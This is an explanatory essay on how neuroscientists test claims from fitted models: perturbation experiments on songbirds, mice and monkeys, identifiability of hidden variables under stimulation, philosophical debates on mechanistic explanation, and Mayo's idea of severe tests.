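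The realistic network shares these features with the circuits it had to imitate, which makes the simulated test easier for it. The test also shows that a good perturbation can be hard to choose. Silencing area B changed the true hit rate by 0 percentage points in the one-way circuit and by 3 in the two-way circuit. With a hit rate near 50%, an experimenter would need about 2,200 trials with light and 2,200 without for a 3-point change to be twice its standard error. The realistic network's average error was 7 points, which is also too large to tell the circuits apart from its hit rate alone.

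A model that accurately predicts the effects of perturbations can help researchers design more effective ones. Sourmpis and colleagues calculated how slightly perturbing each neuron would change a simulated mouse's movement, then stimulated the few dozen neurons with the largest predicted effect. This changed the movement as intended, but the method has so far been shown to work only in simulation.

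### Fitting models to stimulation data

Models can also be fitted to data that include stimulation. Tolle, Balsells-Rodas and colleagues (2026) proved in *Identifying Neural Dynamics Using Nonlinear Interventional State Space Models* that, under certain conditions, fitting to such data determines a model's hidden variables.

Recordings made without disturbing the neurons don't uniquely determine a model's hidden variables. Suppose one hidden variable persists and another fades quickly. A second model could use their sum and difference instead, with its equations adjusted to match, and would predict exactly the same recordings. In a linear model, this mixing leaves the time constants unchanged, so a line attractor remains a line attractor. But it changes which neurons appear to contribute to each variable, and a researcher needs to know which neurons contribute in order to target them with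 a laser.

Now suppose that a pulse overwrites the persistent variable and leaves the other alone. In the second model, the pulse would have to change both the sum and the difference while preserving a particular combination of them. Tolle and colleagues rule this out by requiring a pulse to replace whatever variables it reaches:

$$x_{t+1} = m_t \odot g(x_t) + B u_t + \varepsilon_t$$

The function *g* gives the normal dynamics, $u_t$ is the stimulation, *B* determines which variables it reaches, and $\varepsilon_t$ is noise. The list $m_t$ has a 0 for each variable that the pulse replaces and a 1 for each of the others, and $\odot$ means multiplying entry by entry. The data determine the variables, except for their order, scale and zero point, if for every pair of variables some stimulation reaches one but not the other. Nejatbakhsh and Wang proved this for linear dynamics in 2025, and the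 new proof extends it to nonlinear dynamics.

The nonlinear extension matters for disputes about decision-making. In simulations, Tolle and colleagues compared three circuits: one that settles to a single state, a line attractor, and one with two stable states. A linear model fitted to stimulation data recovered the first two circuits but merged the third circuit's two stable states into one. The nonlinear model recovered all three.

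In the simulations, more pulses helped, and varying their strength helped more than making their timing irregular. Pulses of one strength at regular intervals, a common design in real experiments, worked worst. The usual accuracy score, which is computed with the whole recording as input to the model, stayed near its maximum even when the model had the wrong hidden variables. The model's accuracy in predicting an entire trial from its starting point was a much better guide to whether those variables were right.

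The team then used real recordings of responses to electrical pulses. In recordings from one monkey's prefrontal cortex (685 trials with stimulation and 686 without), the nonlinear model predicted the stimulated trials better than the linear model did. For one person with epilepsy, the team fitted the models without data from one stimulation site, then predicted the responses to stimulation there. The nonlinear model's predictions correlated with the recorded responses at 0.71, compared with 0.37 for the linear model. However, the site was only 3.5 millimetres from one used in the fitting, and the test had ten trials.

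Nobody knows the true hidden variables in these brains, so accurate predictions don't confirm that the model recovered them. An electrical pulse may also add to a circuit's activity without replacing it, which violates the assumption behind the proof, although the method still worked in simulations that departed somewhat from that assumption. More fundamentally, the method requires the recorded activity to determine every hidden variable at each moment. This requirement isn't met when important neurons go unrecorded, so the method does not remove the problem that Qian and colleagues found.

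### When silencing exaggerates what an area does

Even a large effect on behaviour can mislead researchers about what the silenced neurons do. *Acute off-target effects of neural circuit manipulations* (Otchy, Wolff and colleagues, 2015) examined the courtship song of zebra finches. The song's timing is thought to come from a brain area called HVC, which receives excitation from another area, Nif.

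The researchers injected muscimol into Nif on both sides of the brain in five birds. The birds sang within about 20 minutes, but the song was so degraded that it resembled the babbling of young birds. The same dose injected 300 to 500 micrometres above Nif, closer to HVC, had no effect, so the drug had probably not leaked into HVC. These results alone would suggest that Nif stores or produces part of the song.

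The researchers then destroyed Nif in another five birds. These birds did not sing for two days, and when they began again, their songs were almost the same as before. They could not have relearned the song by practising.

Recordings from HVC explain the contradiction. In four birds that lost most of Nif on one side, spontaneous activity in HVC fell sharply, then recovered over several hours. Some of the first songs after the damage were badly degraded, but by the third day HVC's pattern of activity during song was back to normal. HVC could produce the song without Nif but needed time to adjust to the loss of excitation.

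A made-up example shows how this can happen. Suppose an HVC neuron needs 10 units of excitation to fire and gets 7 from the previous neuron in the song's sequence and 4 from Nif. Removing Nif leaves only 7, so the sequence stops, even though Nif's input carried no information about which note comes next. If the neuron's threshold then drifts down to 6, the sequence runs again. Otchy and colleagues simulated a chain of neurons that adjusted in this way. The chain slowed down and often stopped early before recovering, as the birds' songs did.

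They found a similar discrepancy in rats trained to press a lever twice, 700 milliseconds apart. Muscimol in the motor cortex severely impaired five rats. The researchers later destroyed one of these rats' motor cortex, and ten days later the rat performed normally.

Otchy and colleagues call an input permissive if a behaviour needs its activity but gets no essential information from it, and instructive if it supplies information the behaviour needs. Silencing an input is often not enough to show which kind it is. Reardon (2015), in *Brain Manipulation Studies May Produce Spurious Links to Behavior*, reports that Karl Deisseroth, a pioneer of optogenetics, was not surprised that temporary and permanent interventions had different effects, because the brain operates on several timescales.

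The duration and method of the perturbation may also matter. *Holistic Motor Control of Zebra Finch Song Syllable Sequences* reports that 200 milliseconds of light on Nif's axons in HVC left the song intact in four birds. The same kind of light had changed HVC's firing in anaesthetised birds. HVC may tolerate a brief disturbance of this input but not its sudden loss, or the light may have disturbed the input less than muscimol did.

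### When other neurons hide the effect

Silencing too little can cause the opposite error. While a mouse waits to respond, neurons in both halves of ALM show activity that predicts which way it will lick. Li, Daie and colleagues (2016), in *Robust neuronal dynamics in premotor cortex during motor planning*, briefly silenced one half or both. The table shows the results expected under four possible arrangements.

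| Where the plan is held | After silencing one half | After silencing both halves |
|---|---|---|
| In each half separately, with no exchange | The silenced half does not recover | Neither half recovers |
| In both halves, each of which needs the other | Neither half recovers | Neither half recovers |
| In both halves, either of which can restore the other | The silenced half recovers | Neither half recovers |
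| In another area, which drives both halves | The silenced half recovers | Both halves recover |

The activity recovered quickly after one-sided silencing. Hu and colleagues report that after two-sided silencing, it had not recovered by the end of the waiting period. Only the third arrangement fits both results. A researcher who had tried only one-sided silencing might have concluded that ALM does not hold the plan, and two-sided silencing alone could not have distinguished the first three arrangements.

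However, the thalamus loses much of its activity when ALM is silent, so the plan may depend on both areas working together. Timing probably matters too, because in *Probing Cortical Activity During Head-Fixed Behavior*, one-sided inhibition during the waiting period biased mice towards licking on the inhibited side. If the silenced half needs time to recover, silencing that ends just before the movement should affect the choice more than silencing that ends earlier.

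Brain areas that control eye movements show the same kind of backup over longer periods. According to *Methods matter*, destroying either the frontal eye field or the superior colliculus causes only a temporary deficit, but destroying both causes a lasting one. So even if destroying one area has no lasting effect, that area may still have contributed in the intact animal.

Behaviour can recover without the circuit going back to its old way of working. *Recovery of a learned behavior despite partial restoration of neuronal dynamics* describes songbirds whose song broke down for 30 to 90 days after researchers permanently muted many inhibitory neurons in HVC. The song eventually returned to nearly its original form, but some activity in HVC remained abnormal.

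A negative result is more convincing when the researcher has recorded the targeted neurons to confirm that their activity changed, simultaneously silenced any other neurons likely to take over their role, and collected enough trials to detect an effect of the predicted size. A positive result also needs recordings from the areas that receive the neurons' signals, to check whether those areas still work normally.

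Stimulation can also create patterns of activity that the animal never produces. Vinograd and colleagues checked that their stimulated neurons were about as active as when the mouse watched a fight. But it is still unusual for five neurons to fire in step with a laser, and the result shows what the circuit can do when driven that way. To find out whether the circuit works like this during a fight, researchers could briefly silence the $x_1$ neurons partway through one and see whether the slow activity and the attack continue.

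## Judging how much a claim has earned

The line attractor in the hypothalamus and the verbal descriptions of V4 neurons both came from fitted models, but researchers went on to change the activity of living neurons only in the hypothalamus. How much that difference matters depends on what a model has to do to explain a neuron, and philosophers of neuroscience disagree about this.

### Mapping a model onto a mechanism

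In *The Explanatory Force of Dynamical and Mathematical Models in Neuroscience* (2011), Kaplan and Craver proposed a strict requirement for a model to explain something the brain does. The model's variables must plausibly correspond to components of the mechanism responsible, or to their activities, properties or organisation, and the dependencies between variables must plausibly correspond to causal relations between components.

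In *Phenomenological Laws and Mechanistic Explanations*, Siegel and Craver (2023) start from the premise that explaining how a system does something means citing what produces it. A model that only relates inputs to outputs describes the behaviour more precisely but leaves out what produces it. They compare explaining behaviour with such a model to saying that a sleeping pill works because it has a "dormitive virtue".

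They add that the same equation can explain one thing and not another. If someone heats a balloon with a hair dryer until it pops, the ideal gas law helps explain why it popped, because the rise in temperature was a cause. The law doesn't explain why gases expand when heated, since that is what it states. Similarly, a digital twin can help explain why a V4 neuron fired at a particular moment, by showing that the response depended on a dark, shiny patch in the picture, but it can't explain why the neuron responds to such patches.

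Ross (2015), in *Dynamical Models and Explanation in Neuroscience*, quotes Kaplan as saying that one matching variable and one matching dependency can be enough to meet the requirement. Kaplan also wrote in 2011 that adding relevant detail improves an explanation, but Siegel and Craver deny that the requirement implies this.

Ross's objection is that some good explanations work by leaving the mechanism out. Many neurons start firing very slowly when the current into them passes a threshold, then speed up smoothly as it rises. Physiologists call this class I excitability. It occurs in crabs and in most neurons of the mammalian cortex, although the cells differ greatly in their ion channels. There are more than 100 kinds of potassium channel alone. In 1986, Ermentrout and Kopell proved that a large family of models of such neurons all reduce to one equation:

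$$\theta' = (1-\cos\theta) + (1+\cos\theta)\,r$$

Here $\theta$ is the neuron's position in its firing cycle, $\theta'$ is how fast that position changes, and *r* is the input measured from the threshold. Substituting $x = \tan(\theta/2)$ turns the equation into $x' = x^2 + r$. For positive *r*, one full cycle takes $\pi/\sqrt{r}$, so the firing rate is $\sqrt{r}/\pi$. Whatever channels the cell has, the rate starts from zero and doubles when *r* rises from 0.01 to 0.04.

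No component of the cell corresponds to $\theta$, so the equation does not meet Kaplan and Craver's requirement. Yet Ross argues that the reduction explains why such different neurons behave alike, and that adding any one neuron's channels would make the explanation worse.

Kaplan and Craver had already replied to arguments of this kind, saying that pointing out a similar pattern in other systems doesn't explain the original system. Ross answers that the shared pattern is what these neuroscientists want to explain. Both points seem right, because explaining why all these neurons behave alike is different from explaining how one of them produces that behavior. Fitted models usually lead to claims about how a particular neuron or circuit works, and Ross's example doesn't exempt those claims from the requirement.

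Some V4 neurons prefer small dots. By Kaplan and Craver's standard, recordings of that preference establish what needs to be explained. An explanation would need evidence about the cells that provide input to such a neuron, for example that cells tuned to corner curves excite it.

### A more abstract match

Cao and Yamins (2021), in *Explanatory models in neuroscience*, accept that explanations describe mechanisms but allow a looser match between model and brain. Neuroscientists already ignore most of the biology when they describe neurons by their firing rates. They have no single brain to explain, because every monkey's V4 is different. Saying that two monkeys both have a V4 assumes some way of translating one animal's neurons into the other's. Cao and Yamins conclude that a model need only match an animal through the same kind of translation that is needed between animals.

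They add a second condition, that the model must be "runnable". It has to take the same kind of input as the brain, including inputs it has never received, and produce the behaviour the researcher wants to explain. This rules out a diagram with one box per brain area, because it can't turn the pixels of a photograph into the name of an object.

For V4 and later visual areas, the usual translation is a weighted sum:

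$$n_i(x) \approx \sum_j a_{ij}\, m_j(x)$$

Here $n_i(x)$ is the response of neuron *i* to picture *x*, $m_j(x)$ is the response of model unit *j*, and the weights $a_{ij}$ stay the same for every picture. Cao and Yamins call the sum a "synthetic neuron". The real neuron corresponds to this sum and need not correspond to any single unit. In the retina, where cells are much more alike from one animal to the next, they expect that it may be possible to match single units to single cells.

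Accurate prediction isn't enough to show that a model works the way a neuron does. In one example, researchers trained a seven-layer network to reproduce the output of a detailed simulation of one cortical neuron. The network predicted the output accurately for new inputs, but its layers don't correspond to anything inside the cell. The only description that fits both the network and the cell is a single box with inputs and an output, which doesn't have enough detail to compute the output of either.

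Cao and Yamins defend using a mixture of hundreds of model units to account for a neuron, against the objection that such a mixture doesn't look like a mechanism. They reply that researchers need the same kind of mixture to match a neuron in one monkey to neurons in another. Anyone who accepts it there should also accept it between a monkey and a model.

The reply depends on weighted sums being the right translation between animals, and Cao and Yamins say nobody has collected enough data to know. They suspect weighted sums are too permissive. For instance, a weighted sum can change the share of cells that prefer faces, which is a real feature of the brain. Han and colleagues' tests with artificial targets also raise doubt, because the model that matched best by weighted sums sometimes had the wrong architecture.

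*Large Language Models as Modal Models in Linguistics* (2026) presents Cao and Yamins's revised criteria as an answer to the worry that Kaplan and Craver's requirement is too strict. But Cao and Yamins think their two conditions together probably rule out more models than that requirement did.

For a single V4 neuron, they would accept evidence that a synthetic neuron from the right layer of a runnable model predicts the V4 neuron's responses about as well as neurons from another monkey do. In the inferotemporal cortex, they report correlations of about 0.7 between networks and neurons and about 0.8 between animals, though the second figure comes from unpublished work. They say the networks therefore capture about 87% of the variance that animals share, but dividing 0.7 by 0.8 and squaring gives only about 77%. By either figure the match is good but incomplete, and they agree that a finished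 explanation would have to close the gap.

### Prediction without understanding

Chirimuuta (2020), in *Prediction versus understanding in computationally enhanced neuroscience*, argues that the models that best predict neurons' responses tend to give scientists the least understanding of those neurons. The argument uses a test from the philosopher Henk de Regt, who holds that scientists find a theory intelligible if they can tell roughly what follows from it without doing the exact calculation. Neurons respond to natural scenes in complicated, nonlinear ways, so an accurate model has to be complicated too, and nobody can tell roughly what a very complicated model will do without running it.

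One of Chirimuuta's cases is software that reads a monkey's intended arm movement from its motor cortex. An early method assumed that each neuron has a preferred direction, and added up those directions, weighting each by how strongly its neuron fired. If a "down" neuron fires strongly and a "left" neuron moderately, anyone can see that the arm should move down and a little to the left. The method's assumptions about the neurons are false, but it remained in use for nearly three decades. Recurrent networks later predicted the movement faster and more accurately, but their builders can't describe in words how the networks relate firing to movement.

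As researchers find better ways to look inside networks, the networks may become easier to understand, but the older models will always be easier. Chirimuuta argues that even if someone wrote out the full equation inside a trained network, it would have far too many terms for a person to get a feel for it.

Models that predict neurons' responses more accurately are probably harder to understand, but this trade-off is only a tendency, and good methods can reduce it. Cowley and colleagues compressed their V4 models with little loss of accuracy, and could then trace how one of the small models detects dots. Some trade-off remains, because the compact models still leave much of the neurons' responses unexplained.

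Another objection is that a false model can't give anyone understanding of a real neuron. Chirimuuta answers that understanding doesn't require literal truth, because people can only grasp nature in simplified form. This may be a good account of how scientists think, but it doesn't entitle them to claim that the neuron works as the simple model does.

Prediction is clearly possible without understanding. The Transmitter's *Can AI do neuroscience without understanding?* describes a transformer that learned to predict the movements of planets in simulated orbits without uncovering the laws that govern them. Chirimuuta also rejects defining the understanding of neurons as the ability to control them, which Bashivan, Kar and DiCarlo suggested in their work using synthetic pictures to control V4.

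Chirimuuta would accept a twin's successful predictions as answers to what a single neuron would have done if the picture had been different. Understanding would also require someone to know why the neuron computes this function and not another. Near misses test part of this, because a person has to predict the response from a description before any computer does.

The three positions differ more about models in general than about single neurons. Under all three, an accurate twin is useful for finding out what a neuron responds to, but accuracy alone doesn't count as proof of how the response arises.

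### Six questions for the reader of a paper

1. What kind of claim is it? A claim about what a neuron responds to needs recordings of its responses. A claim about what a circuit does, or what the animal uses the signal for, usually needs an intervention as well. Check whether the title and abstract make a stronger kind of claim than the results do.

2. Did the test use living neurons, or the model that proposed the claim? Papers on digital twins often write "responses" for predicted responses, so the methods section may be the only place to find out. A second model is a useful intermediate check if it is really different. In the study of dual-feature selectivity, the researchers used a different architecture to check their V4 results because every refit of the first one would have contained the same frozen, pretrained network.

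3. Did a rival hypothesis predict something else? If the paper names no rival, try to think of one. For a preferred picture, the rival might be a simpler feature that the best pictures share. For activity that persists, it might be a signal copied from another area.

4. Did the control get the same search? If the researchers kept the best of 15 pictures for their hypothesis, they should have kept the best of 15 for the control.

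5. Did the researchers choose the cells and thresholds before they saw the result? The researchers who reported dual-feature selectivity separated neurons with graded responses from the rest by how lopsided their responses were, with a cut-off at a skewness of 2. A reviewer pointed out that the examples in the paper were all clear-cut, below 0.75 or above 3.5, and asked about neurons near the cut-off. The researchers replied that they had chosen 2 for convenience, that the neurons form a continuum, and that the main findings don't depend on the exact value. The last point may well be true, but results at two or three other cut-offs would have shown it.

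6. Did the result hold in new animals? Hundreds of neurons from two monkeys are still a sample of two monkeys. If only half of all monkeys had some feature, both animals in a study would have it a quarter of the time.

The second and third questions matter most. A study that tested only its own model, or only predictions that every rival model shares, can't establish the claim, no matter how many neurons it includes. Weak answers to the last three questions justify having less confidence in the result or applying it to fewer cells and animals.

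The table gives the outcome for five cases. A single paper can earn different verdicts for different claims.

| Case | Verdict | Missing evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Language descriptions of V4 cells | Good descriptions of what the twin responds to, but still proposals about the neurons | Recordings from the same neurons during near misses and pictures made from other neurons' descriptions |
| Dual-feature selectivity | Well supported that some ordinary photographs suppress firing, but only plausible that each neuron measures pictures between two particular features | Recordings of responses to the most suppressing pictures from the large set, shown one at a time, in more animals |
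| The retina's omitted-flash circuit | Strong evidence that the timing needs glycinergic inhibition in some mouse cells, which counts against an explanation by bipolar cells alone | The same drug test in salamanders, at several flash rates and with OFF cells |
| The V4 dot detector | Established that some V4 neurons prefer small dots, but the circuit is a proposal | The preferences of the cells that excite such a neuron, and the effect of weakening its inhibition |
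| The hypothalamic line attractor | Strong evidence that these neurons help sustain one another's activity, but not that they do so without other areas or that the activity drives aggression | Silencing the slow neurons during a fight while recording from connected areas |

The hypothalamus model led to the best-supported claim about a mechanism because the researchers used it to choose which neurons to stimulate, and because a rival explanation predicted a different result. Model accuracy doesn't explain the differences between these verdicts. The hypothalamus model had only two hidden variables in the stimulation experiment, far fewer than the number of features in the V4 twins.

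### Severe tests

The philosopher Deborah Mayo argues that a test counts for more when it is severe, meaning that the claim would probably have failed it if the claim were false. If the claim would probably have passed anyway, the result is poor evidence for it, even when the claim is true.

Suppose a V4 neuron fires 20 spikes for anything dark, round and shiny, and 5 for everything else, but a researcher believes that it responds to eyes. In the researcher's photographs, 95% of the eyes have a bright highlight, and 5% of the pictures without eyes contain some other shiny ball. The researcher shows the neuron 20 eyes and 20 other pictures, and will accept the claim if the eyes evoke at least twice as many spikes on average. The expected averages are

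$$0.95 \times 20 + 0.05 \times 5 = 19.25 \quad\text{and}\quad 0.05 \times 20 + 0.95 \times 5 = 5.75$$

The average response to eyes is more than three times the average response to other pictures. The false claim would pass more than 999 times in 1,000, even allowing for luck in which photographs the researcher picks. The difference between the two averages would also be highly significant, because a significance test checks only whether eyes and other pictures evoke different responses, which they do.

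Now suppose the researcher uses matt eyes and marbles instead, and requires matt eyes to evoke on average at least 80% of the response to shiny eyes (16 spikes) and marbles at most 40% (8 spikes). The true averages are 5 spikes for matt eyes and 20 for marbles. If the count varies between showings with a standard deviation of 5, an average over 20 showings has a standard error of about 1.1, so the false claim would almost never pass.

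The second test is a strong check only against confusing eyes with shiny balls. If the neuron responded to any dark disc with a pale ring around it, it might still respond to matt eyes and not to marbles, and the claim about eyes would be wrong. A researcher can't rule out every mistake, so it helps to list the likely ones and say which the test could have caught.

This is also why more data of the same kind often adds little. Recordings from another thousand V4 neurons that prefer small dots would hardly test the proposed circuit, because neurons with dot-shaped inputs would give the same recordings. The claim about the hypothalamus, by contrast, could easily have failed its test, because activity that merely copied a slow signal should have faded almost completely in the 20 seconds between bursts of stimulation.

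### Proposing a claim and asserting it

Someone might object that standards like these would stifle exploration. Most new hypotheses are false, but a false hypothesis can still prompt a good experiment. The theory that oscillating bipolar cells time the omitted-flash response was wrong, but it was specific enough for recordings to contradict it. Many modelers also have no animals to test their models on, and they could publish few of their ideas if journals demanded an intervention for each one.

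The objection is right about proposing a claim, which takes only a reason to take the claim seriously and a feasible experiment that could show it to be false. Before asserting the claim, a researcher needs evidence that it has passed a test it would probably have failed if it were false. Hu and colleagues make a similar distinction when they write that a mechanism found in a model is first a source of hypotheses.

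The history of the spike shows how much a proposal can achieve before anyone knows the mechanism behind it. When Hodgkin and Huxley published their equations in 1952, nobody knew what in the membrane corresponded to the variables that control the flow of ions. Craver has argued that the equations alone were not a full mechanistic explanation, because terms such as "activation" stood in for something unknown. But as Cao and Yamins recount, the equations also gave clues to features of ion channels that nobody had yet discovered. Both sides of the dispute agree that the model is mechanistic once its variables map onto parts of the channels.

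Tanaka and colleagues reasonably offered their three-pathway circuit for the response to an omitted flash as a new hypothesis for experiments to test. But the same 2019 paper states that its approach "confirms" that deep networks learn mechanisms similar to the retina's. The evidence was that the simplified networks agreed with earlier explanations of three other responses. The same group's later analysis gave a different account of the inhibition in one of these, the response to flashes of different strength. Agreement with an existing explanation is not a severe test if that explanation is incomplete.

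Even with two separate standards, proposals take other people months to test, and a twin can produce hypotheses much faster than laboratories can check them. Suppose that 10 of 100 proposals are true. A laboratory that picks among them at random will test ten, on average, for every true one it finds. If the modellers first refit the model, try a second architecture and run the same search on the control, perhaps 90% of the true proposals will survive but only 30% of the false ones. That leaves 9 true proposals and 27 false ones, so the laboratory needs to test only four, on average, for every true one. The checks discard one true proposal, but that loss is usually small compared with the experiments saved.

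It therefore seems fair to expect researchers to run the checks that need only a computer before they propose a claim, and to wait for the animal experiment before they assert it. They should also make the difference clear in the abstract, since many readers will read nothing else. Before the experiment, they should write "the model suggests that corner-selective cells excite this neuron" rather than "corner-selective cells excite this neuron."
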